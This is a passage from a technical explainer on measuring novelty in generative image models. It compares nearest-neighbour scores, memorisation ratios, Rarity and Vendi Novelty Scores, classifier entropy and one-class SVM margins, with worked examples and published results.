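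Adding training data changes the score too. Suppose the data lie along a line with one example per unit of length, and an output sits 2 units off the line, directly above an example. Its score is 2. With ten times as many examples, neighbours are 0.1 apart and the same output scores 20. More data makes the line better defined, so a higher score is reasonable, but scores from training sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

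The effect is much weaker in many dimensions. The distance between neighbours shrinks roughly as N^(−1/D), where N is the number of examples and D the number of dimensions the data fill. With D = 50, ten times as much data reduces this distance by less than 5%.

### Pixels, codes or features

The choice of space matters most, because it determines which images are neighbours. If a white 7 on a black background is shifted sideways until its strokes no longer overlap the original, the distance between the two images is √(2S), where S is the sum of the original's squared pixel values. The distance from the original to a completely black image is only √S, so in pixel space the black image is a closer neighbour of the 7 than the shifted 7 is.

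Das and colleagues computed kNS on pixels and on the VAE's latent codes, and compared the latent version with human judgements. An encoder can learn that a small shift in an image matters little. But this encoder learned which features to keep by training only on digits, so it may give an unfamiliar symbol nearly the same code as a digit, as Bouman and Heskes warned. The distance between the codes is then small even if the reconstruction error is large.

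A third choice is the features of a network already trained on a large set of photographs. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Rare Sample Generation with Pretrained GANs*, measure similarity by the distance between such features because earlier work found that it matches human perception well. These features are less sensitive than pixels to shifts and lighting, but features learned to tell known classes apart may not separate new classes from them.

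*Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows two sets of the ten closest training images for each generated picture of a cat or caracal, one chosen by pixel distance and the other by feature distance. Combining results from several spaces can improve detection. Khan and Ahmad ran nearest-neighbour detectors on many random projections of the data, and in tests on 15 datasets their combined output was more accurate than a single detector's.

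Doubling every coordinate leaves kNS unchanged because the factor cancels, but doubling only some of them can change which example is nearest. kNS therefore avoids only part of the problem that Le Lan and Dinh found with densities.

### Why distances bunch together

In high dimensions, most distances between random points are nearly equal. A squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate, and when there are many terms, the large and small ones tend to average out. If each of D coordinates follows an independent standard normal distribution, the distance between two random points is about √(2D), with a standard deviation of about 1 whatever D is. The distance is therefore about 10 ± 1 in 50 dimensions and 39.6 ± 1 in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST digit, so the typical variation falls from about 10% of the distance to about 2.5%.

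*Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) describes the same effect geometrically: a high-dimensional Gaussian concentrates on a thin shell, and almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. In 50 dimensions, 99.5% of the volume is in the outer tenth of the radius.

When distances are all similar, the numerator and denominator of kNS are nearly equal for most outputs, and the ranking depends on small differences. This affects real images less than random points, because neighbouring pixels depend on one another and the data occupy far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The range can still be narrow. In the latent codes used by Das and colleagues, the average kNS was 1.10 for MNIST outputs that people judged neither novel nor creative, and 1.29 for those judged novel but not creative.

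### The low end: copied training images

A very low kNS suggests that the output is a copy, and researchers who study memorisation in diffusion models use a closely related ratio. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize When They Fail to Memorize*, introduced the usual criterion. The current form, as *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) gives it, is

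r(x) = ‖x − x₍₁₎‖ / ‖x − x₍₂₎‖ < 1/3

where x₍₁₎ and x₍₂₎ are the nearest and second-nearest training examples to the output x. The percentage of outputs that meet the criterion is the memorisation fraction. An output need not match a training image exactly to count. The fraction also doesn't reveal how many different images the model has copied, so a thousand copies of one photograph count the same as one copy each of a thousand.

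Both distances in r are measured from the output, so its denominator differs from that of kNS. For a near-copy the two denominators are almost equal, because the second-nearest example to the output is usually the nearest neighbour of the example it copies. With k = 1, the triangle inequality implies that every output with a kNS below 0.25 meets the criterion and none with a kNS above 0.5 does. Unlike kNS, which can grow without limit, r cannot exceed 1, so it is of little use for finding novelty.

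The value 1/3 is empirical. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, adopted it because it agreed with people's judgements of what counts as a copy. Others have changed it:

- *Smoothing the Score Function* requires the nearest example to be only 1.5 times closer than the second, which is a cut-off of 2/3.
- *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) uses squared distances and an adjustable threshold, so a value of 1/9 there corresponds to 1/3 here.
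- *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) takes the second neighbour from the same class for CIFAR images, so that a car's second neighbour cannot be a deer.
- *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) mentions a different kind of rule, which counts an output as memorised if its similarity to any training image exceeds 3/5.

Results that hold only at one cut-off deserve little weight, but the larger findings are too strong to depend on the choice of cut-off. Gu and colleagues trained a diffusion model on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and found no copies among 10,000 outputs at any point in training. With 1,000 images and ten times the usual number of passes through the data, over 90% of outputs were copies. The largest training set the model would copy almost completely grew as the images got smaller, from about 1,000 images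 at 32 × 32 pixels to slightly over 4,000 at 16 × 16 and about 8,000 at 8 × 8.

Their oddest result was that more than 65% of outputs were copies when they gave the 50,000 images random labels and trained the model to use them. This may be because each label singles out a small group of images, so the model is in effect trained on many small sets instead of one large one.

Merger and Goldt measured how isolated each CIFAR-10 training image was by its average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours, and found that diffusion models copied isolated images more often. They explain this with a theory in which the model blends the training examples near a point if the expected number within a certain radius is large, but can only return to a single example if that number is close to zero.

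The ratio risks being circular because the same distance gives a lower ratio where data are sparse. The output at 18 has r = 2/6, exactly on the cut-off, though it is no closer to the data than the output at 5. Merger and Goldt guarded against this by computing the same distances for unseen test images, which the model cannot have copied.

They find that models copy more strongly from classes with more internal variety, which does not fit easily with other results. When Gu and colleagues mixed more varied ImageNet dogs into the CIFAR-10 dogs, copying became slightly less common. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that models first memorise strings made of common pieces. That result need not conflict with the others, since such a string can still have no close neighbour as a whole, but the effect of variety remains unsettled.

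Duplicates cause more trouble for the ratio than sparse data do. If a training set contains two nearly identical photographs and the model copies them, both distances are tiny and r can be close to 1, in which case the criterion misses the copy. Merger and Goldt list duplication among the known causes of copying, so the test may miss the images that a model is most likely to copy.

For each training image, *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) divides the distance to the closest unseen real image by the distance to the closest generated image. A ratio above 1 means that the closest generated image is nearer to the training image than the closest unseen real image is. The ratio varies with the images sampled and, like every test of this kind, needs a meaningful distance. The paper's preferred measure for individual images is how much the model's density at an image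 depends on having trained on that image.

### The Rarity Score

An image can also be unusual without leaving the region that the data cover. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Rarity Score*, designed a score for such images. Each real example r gets a ball whose radius NN_k(r) is the distance to its k-th nearest real neighbour. The Rarity Score of an output g is the radius of the smallest ball that contains it:

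Rarity(g) = min NN_k(r), over all real examples r with d(g, r) ≤ NN_k(r)

If no ball contains the output, the score is undefined. Han and colleagues chose this because they could not guarantee the quality of images outside the balls.

The table gives the scores of four outputs on the line with the original seven training examples and k = 1.

| Output | kNS | Local outlier factor | Copying ratio r | Rarity Score |
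|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 2.5, midway between two examples | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At 5, outside the dense group | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | undefined |
| At 18, beside the sparse group | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 4 |
| At 20, an exact copy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

kNS puts the output at 5 first, while the Rarity Score leaves it out. The exact copy gets a high Rarity Score because the example it copies is itself rare. Someone who wants images that are both rare and original should therefore check for copying as well.

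Han and colleagues took 30,000 real images and 10,000 generated ones and measured distances between their features in VGG16, a network trained to classify photographs. Among generated faces, images with colourful makeup or elaborate hats scored highest, and plain, formal portraits scored lowest. Among generated wild animals, typical tigers scored lowest, and pale lionesses were among the highest. On less carefully selected image sets, even the low-scoring pictures were often unclear, because the real images were noisy too.

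Setting k to 3 left under 30% of outputs without a score. A smaller k shrinks the balls and leaves more outputs without one. For outputs that already had a score at k = 3, increasing k changed their ranking only a little, with average rank correlations of at least 0.8.

The missing scores matter more in a search for novelty. Lee and colleagues found that outputs with no Rarity Score can be sharp and free of artefacts, because balls around a limited number of examples do not cover the whole region that real images occupy. The score can therefore be undefined for both an excellent new design and a smeared face.

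Average scores can mislead for the same reason. In Lee and colleagues' tests on faces, a sampling method that favours sparse regions raised the average Rarity Score from 18.88 to 24.71. However, the share of outputs inside the covered region fell from 69% to 39%, so the average left out about six in ten outputs because they had no score. Their own proposed method, which accepts only outputs inside the region, reached an average of 23.50.

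### The Vendi Novelty Score

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how much one item adds to the diversity of a set. They start from the Vendi Score, which is roughly the number of truly different items in a set. To compute it, one fills a table with the similarity of every pair of items, divides by the number of items, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which add up to one. The version they use for each class is

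VS₂ = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Ten identical images have a single nonzero eigenvalue of 1, so VS₂ = 1. Ten unrelated images have ten eigenvalues of 0.1, so VS₂ = 10. Nine identical images and one unrelated image have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so VS₂ = 1/0.82 ≈ 1.22.

The novelty of an image x with respect to a class c is the change in the logarithm when x joins the class:

Δ_c(x) = log VS₂(c with x) − log VS₂(c)

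Adding the unrelated image to nine identical ones gives log 1.22, or about 0.20, while adding a tenth identical image gives 0. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two images' features, which come from the second-to-last layer of a classifier. In the exact formula, x affects the result only through its average squared cosine with the members of the class, so the score is quite different from kNS. An image very close to one unusual training example counts as familiar under a nearest-neighbour score, but it may add diversity if it differs from most of the class.

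To save time, Pasarkar and Dieng keep only the main direction of each class. They then add up the novelty over the classes that the classifier considers most likely:

VNS(x) = Σ N_c p_c(x)^γ Δ_c(x) − g · S(x)

Here N_c is the size of class c, p_c(x) is the probability that the classifier gives that class, and γ is an adjustable exponent. S(x) is a similar measure for the whole training set, and g is either 0 or 1. Unlike kNS, the score therefore needs a labelled training set and a classifier.

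The evaluation compared the Vendi Novelty Score with eleven other methods on three benchmarks, each with one set of ordinary images and several unfamiliar sets. One of the eleven was a plain nearest-neighbour distance between features, without the division used in kNS. The results for ImageNet-1K, which contains photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, are averages over three classifiers. The AUROCs below compare the plain distance with the Vendi Novelty Score.

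| Ordinary images | Unfamiliar images | Nearest-neighbour distance | Vendi Novelty Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.897 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of six sets | 0.922 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.770 | 0.787 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of six sets | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-Hard, a difficult set | 0.575 | 0.752 |
| ImageNet-1K | Textures | 0.937 | 0.920 |
| ImageNet-1K | Average of five sets | 0.791 | 0.885 |

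The Vendi Novelty Score had the best average AUROC on all three benchmarks. Its advantage over plain distance was small on the two CIFAR benchmarks, and plain distance did better on textures. Both were far better at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 than diffusion-model reconstruction was in tests by Javid and colleagues. But the classifiers had class labels, which a diffusion model trained only on images does not have.

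Much of the large gain on ImageNet probably comes from the classifier's probabilities. The closest competing method there, which measures distance from the centre of each class, had an average AUROC of 0.868. When Pasarkar and Dieng weighted its distances by class probability in the same way, its average rose to 0.883, close to their own score's 0.885. The competing method was much slower, taking 65 milliseconds per image on one of the networks, compared with 0.8 for theirs.

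The Vendi Novelty Score also needs few stored examples. With 1% of the ImageNet training images it did as well as with all of them, since a small sample is enough to estimate the main direction of a class. Its settings are harder to choose because real novel images would not be available in advance. Pasarkar and Dieng picked them by testing on images of random noise, which they acknowledge may not resemble the inputs a detector receives in use.

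## What does classifier entropy detect?

Classifier entropy (ICE) detects images that a classifier cannot confidently assign to one of its classes. Some of these show something new, but others are ordinary images that could belong to either of two known classes. The score also misses new kinds of object that share the features the classifier uses to recognise a known class.

### Computing the score

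Das and colleagues define it as

ICE = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to class i, and the sum runs over all the known classes. Here are three cases with ten classes.

| Probabilities | ICE |
|---|---|
| 10% on every class | 3.32 bits |
| 50% on each of two classes | 1 bit |
| 99% on one class, the rest shared equally by the other nine | 0.11 bits |

The maximum entropy is log₂ of the number of classes, or 9.97 bits for 1,000 classes, so scores from classifiers with different numbers of classes aren't comparable. If a ten-digit classifier gives 4 and 9 a probability of one half each, the image gets less than a third of the maximum score. ICE therefore ranks that image well below one given equal probability for all ten digits.

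The probabilities come from a formula called softmax. The last layer of the network gives each class a number fᵢ, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σ exp(fᵣ)

The class probabilities always add up to one, so the classifier cannot indicate that an image belongs to none of its classes. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one logit is 5 higher than the other nine, its class gets 94%, whether the logits are all high or all low. An image that matches one class poorly and the rest even worse can therefore have low entropy.

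### Objectness rewards the opposite

Das and colleagues give "objectness" as another name for ICE. This is confusing, because Kégl and colleagues use the word for the Inception Score, which treats entropy the opposite way. In bits, the Inception Score is

log₂(objectness) = entropy of the average probabilities − average ICE

The first term raises objectness when the outputs are varied, and the second lowers it when the classifier is uncertain about each output. Suppose a model draws all ten digits equally often and the classifier assigns 99% probability to the right digit each time. The difference is 3.32 − 0.11 = 3.21 bits, which gives an objectness of 9.25 out of a possible 10. If the classifier instead assigns 10% to every class for every output, the difference is zero and objectness is 1, its minimum. Each of these outputs nevertheless gets the maximum novelty score under ICE.

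Objectness also can't score a single image. The average probabilities are then the image's own, so the difference is always zero.

### Confidence as a detector

Using classifier probabilities to find unfamiliar inputs goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They treated a low value of the highest class probability, known as softmax confidence, as a sign that the classifier was wrong or the input unfamiliar. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and says their baseline is still not trivial to beat.

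Confidence and ICE can rank images differently. Confidence is 50% both for an image split evenly between two classes and for one with 50% on one class and the rest shared equally by nine others, but ICE is 1 bit for the first and 2.58 bits for the second. In practice, the two scores perform similarly. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the probabilities from an equal distribution, which is log₂ of the number of classes minus ICE. Its AUROCs closely tracked those of confidence, so results for confidence are a reasonable guide to ICE.

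The table gives their results for a classifier trained on MNIST digits.

| Unfamiliar images | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters from other alphabets | 86% | 0.96 |
| Printed characters | 92% | 0.85 |
| Black-and-white photographs | 87% | 0.95 |
| Gaussian noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| Uniform noise | 83% | 0.99 |

The classifier was confident about all of these, only somewhat less so than about digits. Its confidence is therefore useful for ranking images but misleading as a probability. Flagging only images with confidence below 50% would miss at least seven in ten of the handwritten characters, because their average confidence could not otherwise be as high as 86%.

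Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, state the assumption behind such methods. They expect a well-trained network to assign familiar inputs to a class and to give unfamiliar ones similar probabilities across classes. However, a network can also give similar probabilities to a familiar input's possible classes, or confidently assign an unfamiliar input to one class.

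### Familiar images that are hard to label

Some ordinary images are ambiguous, such as a hastily written 7 that could be a 1. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, the classifier's average confidence was 86% both on digits it got wrong and on characters from other alphabets. A score based on confidence can't reliably separate these two groups.

Li and colleagues found the same problem in ImageNet, where many photographs contain objects from several of the 1,000 classes. They used human annotators' labels to identify these photographs. Classifiers were much less certain about them than about the rest, as they should be when more than one answer is right. But the AUROC for distinguishing them from photographs of kinds outside the 1,000 classes was only about 0.6.

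*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports a larger test of 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers that shared one architecture but were trained differently. The table shows average AUROCs for three of the detectors. The second detector compares an image's features with those of its nearest training examples, and GRAM uses statistics from several layers of the network.

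| Detector | Unfamiliar against correctly classified | Unfamiliar against misclassified | Misclassified against correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

Softmax confidence was the best of the three when the familiar images were easy, but by far the worst when they were hard. It detected the classifier's mistakes nearly as well as it detected unfamiliar images. GRAM could not detect the mistakes at all, which is an advantage in a novelty score.

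### Unfamiliar images that are easy to label

A classifier learns only what separates its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. It classified many of them as trucks, with almost the same spread of confidence as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate these dogs from trucks. Its training had not required it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a truck.

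Larger classifiers made similar errors. For ImageNet classifiers, confidence and entropy did no better than chance at identifying photographs of striped textures as unfamiliar. Across 14 models and three sets of unfamiliar images, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones. An entropy threshold set the same way accepted more than 60%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a ReLU network's confidence eventually rises as inputs move away from the training data in almost every direction. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there each logit changes at a constant rate, and unless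 two classes have exactly the same rate, the top class's lead over the others grows without limit.

Suppose ten classes start with equal logits, and the top class's logit pulls ahead of each of the others by one unit for every unit of distance. As the distance grows from 1 to 10, the top class's probability rises from 23% to 99.96% and ICE falls from 3.22 bits to 0.006 bits. Bouman and Heskes found that the same linearity lets autoencoders rebuild points far outside their training data.

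The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have upper and lower limits. To test whether these limits help, Hein and colleagues brightened images of random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident, then cut the pixel values back to the permitted range. For the MNIST classifier, the median brightening factor was only 1.5, and confidence stayed above 95% for 98.7% of the images after their pixel values were cut back. The other three classifiers they tested did no better.

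The researchers also tried to remedy this by adding noise images during training. They altered each image to raise the classifier's confidence, then trained the network to give every class the same probability on the altered image. The AUROCs below compare ordinary training with this method. "Altered noise" means noise images changed to make the classifier as confident as possible.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
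|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 0.972 | 0.998 |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.883 | 0.912 |
| MNIST | Altered noise | 0.031 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.850 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered noise | 0.035 | 0.999 |

The method nearly solved the problem for noise and helped with house numbers. It helped little with letters and not at all with CIFAR-100, the two cases most like a search for new kinds.

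### Searching for confident mistakes

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm to search for images that a classifier would label with high confidence. The algorithm started with random images, changed them at random, and kept a new image whenever the classifier gave it a higher confidence for some class than the previous best. In fewer than 50 rounds, it found images for every digit that a digit classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence, though none looked like digits. That confidence corresponds to an ICE of about 0.002 bits, so the score would rank these images among the least novel possible.

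ImageNet was harder. When the algorithm changed pixels separately, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was about 22% after 20,000 rounds. When it evolved regular patterns instead, the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these patterns contained a distinctive feature of the class, such as a baseball's red stitching on white, but not the object itself.

Nguyen and colleagues favour the explanation that a classifier divides up the whole space of images, so the region it gives to a class can be far larger than the area occupied by that class's training examples. The classifier gives high confidence to an image deep inside that region even if the image is far from the examples. Adding the fooling images to the training data as an eleventh class did not stop new images from fooling the digit classifier, even after 15 rounds of retraining. For the ImageNet classifier, one round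 of such retraining cut the median confidence on newly evolved patterns from 88% to 12%.

These images came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often a generative model would produce such images by accident. But some people would call some of them creative. The researchers entered some of their evolved images in a selective competition at a university art museum, which accepted and displayed them.

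### Do classifiers answer a different question?

Li and colleagues argue that such failures follow from the approach itself. A novelty detector should determine whether an image comes from a different source. Entropy and confidence instead measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to give, and feature distances measure how unusual the network's representation of the image is. These measures often correlate with whether the source is different, but not always, and a better formula for the score would not change that.

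Their clearest example for features uses a network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. The new kind was dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The researchers scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary:

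d² = (e − μ) Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)ᵀ

Here e is the image's features, μ is their average for a class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. The AUROC for dogs was 0.537, barely better than chance.

To find out how well any method could do with a network's features, the researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier given labelled features from both ordinary and novel images, and tested it on new examples of each. A real detector would have no novel images to train on. On difficult sets, even the oracle made errors with features from four ImageNet networks. With a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was still more than 5 points below perfect.

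This shortfall is good evidence that much of the missing information is hard to recover from the features. Li and colleagues call the shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a curved boundary might separate features that a linear one cannot.

A detector may miss a new kind even when the features contain the information needed to detect it. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, and a new kind differs from the known ones by three standard deviations in just one of them. A detector that used only that feature would have an AUROC of about 0.97. A distance that added up all 100 would have an AUROC of about 0.67, because ordinary variation in the other 99 would mask the difference.

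To measure this effect, the researchers applied principal component analysis to the ordinary and novel features together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. Choosing the best of four settings on the test data inflates the gain a little, but probably by much less than 10 points. The choice also didn't transfer to other kinds of novelty. For one network, the components that worked best for new kinds of object worsened detection of textures and wildlife photographs. Someone looking for designs that nobody has seen cannot know which features will matter.

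The usual repairs have similar limits:

- Ensembles combine several classifiers and treat disagreement between them as a sign of novelty. With more ordinary data the classifiers come to agree, though new kinds of object are no less possible. In a test that approximated an ensemble mathematically, detection got worse as the training set grew.
- Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain about a collection of foreign images. It improved detection of most new kinds but lowered accuracy on altered images of known kinds by over 10%.
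- An extra class for "anything else" works only if its training examples resemble the new kinds. In a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, it caught bottles and cans but not hamsters.

### The case for using classifiers anyway

The best reply is that a detector can be useful without measuring novelty directly, as long as its results usually agree with those of a measure that does. On current benchmarks they often do. Krumpl and colleagues report 0.907 for softmax confidence, averaged over many training methods and kinds of unfamiliar image, although the average excludes ordinary images that the classifier got wrong. The Vendi Novelty Score, which relies on a classifier, also separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 far better than diffusion reconstruction did. Li and colleagues themselves accept that simple scores such as confidence remain competitive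 with newer ones, and that pretraining on many classes generally helps.

Defenders also argue that better classifiers will make better detectors, and detection did generally improve with accuracy among the 54 models that Li and colleagues tested. But when Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, detection improved only until accuracy reached that of a standard network, about 76%, and then got slightly worse. They attribute the decline to training methods that blend images or soften labels, which raise accuracy but also narrow the gap between the outputs for familiar and unfamiliar images.

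Some apparent failures also result from flawed tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a benchmark whose "novel" images included a class from the classifier's training data. Correcting this raised an AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper describes this finding and that of Li and colleagues as reinforcing each other.

This defence is strongest when the unfamiliar images are very different from the training data. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that methods applied to an already trained classifier often stop improving when the new kinds resemble the known ones. In a search for new designs, they usually do, because a promising new chair still looks a lot like a chair. Classifier entropy is therefore better suited to removing very different images than to finding new kinds that resemble known ones.

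### When entropy becomes a target

Training a generator to raise a score makes the score's weaknesses more serious, because the generator will produce whatever raises it. If high entropy is the only goal, a smudge that the classifier can't identify scores as well as a new design.

Creative adversarial networks, introduced by Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017) in *CAN*, add a second goal to the ordinary adversarial network, in which a generator makes images and a second network learns to tell them from real ones. The generator's images must still pass as art, but it is also rewarded when a style classifier cannot confidently assign them to a known style. The reward is highest when the classifier gives every style the same probability, and the method needs training images with style labels. Das and colleagues trace the idea to a psychological theory in which ambiguity makes a work more arousing.

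The two goals conflict, since the first keeps images near existing art and the second moves them away from its styles. The result may be a new style or a mixture of existing styles that the classifier can't separate, and the reward is the same in either case.

Golan, Nitzan and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation*, steer away from known kinds without computing entropy. Their method works on a diffusion model that generates images from text, and it needs no further training. For a prompt such as "a new type of pet", each step goes as follows:

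1. The diffusion model estimates what the finished image will look like.
2. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, names the pet it sees, such as "cat".
3. The method adds this name to a growing list of things to avoid.
4. The next step moves the image towards the prompt and away from the list.

The last step uses the formula

v = v₋ + w(v₊ − v₋)

where v₊ is the change that the model would make for the prompt, v₋ is the change it would make for the list, and w sets the strength of the steering. When w is above 1, the image moves further from the listed kinds than the prompt alone would take it.

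Adaptive negative prompting treats blends differently from an entropy reward. An even mixture of cat and dog has an ICE of 1 bit, so an entropy reward would score it higher than a plain cat. Adaptive negative prompting can add both names to its list of negative prompts, which then steers the image away from both animals.

The list has to be updated as the image forms. The best version of the researchers' method had a novelty score of 0.401, based on GPT-4o's classifications. When they used a fixed list of 28 common kinds, the score was 0.100. When they kept only the latest name at each step, it was 0.060, because the image could drift back to a kind it had already left. Just asking for a "creative" object gave 0.230.

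GPT-4o could not assign about 87% of the method's pets to any known kind. On its own, this would be weak evidence of creativity, because a badly deformed cat is also hard to classify. ConceptLab, an earlier method, maximises an image's distance from known kinds in the feature space of a network that matches pictures with text. Golan and colleagues found that it produced deformed objects, such as cups with no cavity and sofas with no seat.

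They therefore checked separately whether the objects still belonged to their category. On an automatic check, the best version scored 0.917, close to the 0.933 for simply asking for a creative object. In a study with 25 participants, people rated the method's images highly both for novelty and for being recognisable as the requested kind of object. The earlier creative methods made images more novel but clearly less recognisable.

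## What does the margin of a one-class classifier measure?

The one-class margin measures how much of the training data lies close to an output, minus a threshold the classifier learns. Unlike classifier entropy, it needs no class labels. But the margin hardly changes once an output is far from all the data, and its scale depends on the software. Das and colleagues computed it on latent codes instead of images, so their margin misses anything the encoder leaves out.

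### How the classifier draws its boundary

The usual choice is the one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM), described in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf and colleagues, 2001). It fits a function that is positive in the region where most of the data lie and negative elsewhere.

The method compares points using a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two points. Das and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel:

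K(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

Two identical points have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as the points move apart. A larger γ makes it fall faster. With γ = 0.1, the value Das and colleagues chose, the similarity is 0.90 for points 1 unit apart and 0.08 for points 5 units apart.

Using a kernel amounts to moving every point x to a new position Φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions. Training looks for a flat boundary in that space with most of the data on one side and the origin on the other. It minimises

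½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0. Here w is the direction the boundary faces, ρ is the threshold, n is the number of training points, and ξᵢ is how far point i falls short of the threshold. The first two terms push the boundary away from the origin, and the last one adds a cost for each point left outside.

The solution gives each training point a weight αᵢ between 0 and 1/(νn), and the weights add up to 1. The margin of an output x is then

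f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) − ρ

The margin is positive for outputs inside the boundary and negative for outputs outside it. Only the training points with a weight above zero, called support vectors, affect the margin.

The setting ν limits the fraction of training points that fall outside the boundary. Each point outside has the maximum weight, 1/(νn), and the weights add up to 1, so at most νn points can be outside. Because no weight can exceed 1/(νn), at least νn points must be support vectors. Das and colleagues set ν to 0.15, so up to 15% of their ordinary training images could fall outside. If new ordinary outputs are distributed like the training data, about 1,500 of 9,900 could have a negative margin, so a negative margin alone is weak evidence of novelty.

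### Kernel width and density

When ν = 1, each weight can be at most 1/n, so all n weights must equal 1/n to sum to 1. The sum in the formula is then the average similarity to the training data, which is a kernel density estimate up to a constant factor. Muñoz and Moguerza describe a strong relation between the two methods in general, and cite experiments in which the two performed similarly. The margin therefore has much in common with the probabilistic methods, including the problem Le Lan and Dinh raised about changes of coordinates.

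The kernel has the same width everywhere, so the margin does not adjust for uneven spacing between training examples. For the earlier training examples at 0, 1, 2, 3, 20, 24 and 28, with γ = 0.5 and equal weights of 1, the similarities add up to 0.15 for an output at 5 and 0.14 for an output at 18. These sums are close because both outputs are 2 units from the nearest example. Their kNS values were 2 and 0.5, because the examples near 18 are further apart than those near 5.

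The width also determines whether gaps in the data count as familiar. Suppose half of the training points are at −1 and half at 1. With γ = 0.1, the weighted similarity is 0.90 at the empty midpoint and 0.84 at the training points, so the midpoint counts as more familiar than the data. With γ = 2, the values are 0.14 and 0.50, and the gap counts as unfamiliar. But *LOSDD* (2022) points out that a very large γ makes the boundary fit too closely around individual points. Ordinary outputs between those points can then fall outside it.

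Without examples of real novelty, the right width is hard to know. By default, scikit-learn's *OneClassSVM*, a widely used implementation, sets γ to 1 divided by the product of the number of features and the variance of the data. This setting adjusts for the overall spread of the data but not its shape.

### Why distant outputs get the same score

Far from the data, every similarity is close to zero, so the margin approaches −ρ. An example in the scikit-learn documentation shows how quickly this happens. It has five training points on a line, at 0, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 and 1, with ν = 0.5 and γ = 1. The two end points fall outside the boundary, and ρ is about 2.05.

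The table extends the example to points further away. The last column is minus the natural logarithm of the weighted sum of similarities.

| Position | Weighted sum of similarities | Margin | Minus the log of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.06 | 0.001 | −0.72 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.32 | −0.55 |
| 3 | 0.019 | −2.04 | 3.96 |
| 10 | almost 0 | −2.05 | 81 |
| 100 | almost 0 | −2.05 | 9,801 |

The margins at 10 and 100 are the same to every digit a computer normally stores. This doesn't matter if the only aim is to reject both points, but someone ranking candidates for a new design cannot use the margin to tell a moderately unusual output from one completely unlike the data.

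Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018) argue in *Towards Explaining Anomalies* that a measure of how outlying a point is should keep growing with distance. The sum of similarities can't do this, so they propose the logarithm in the last column. For distant points, it is roughly γ times the squared distance to the nearest support vector, which makes it similar to a nearest-neighbour score. They also require that the measure never be negative. The logarithm meets this requirement if the weights add up to 1, but in this example they add up to more.

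### Why margins can be in the hundreds

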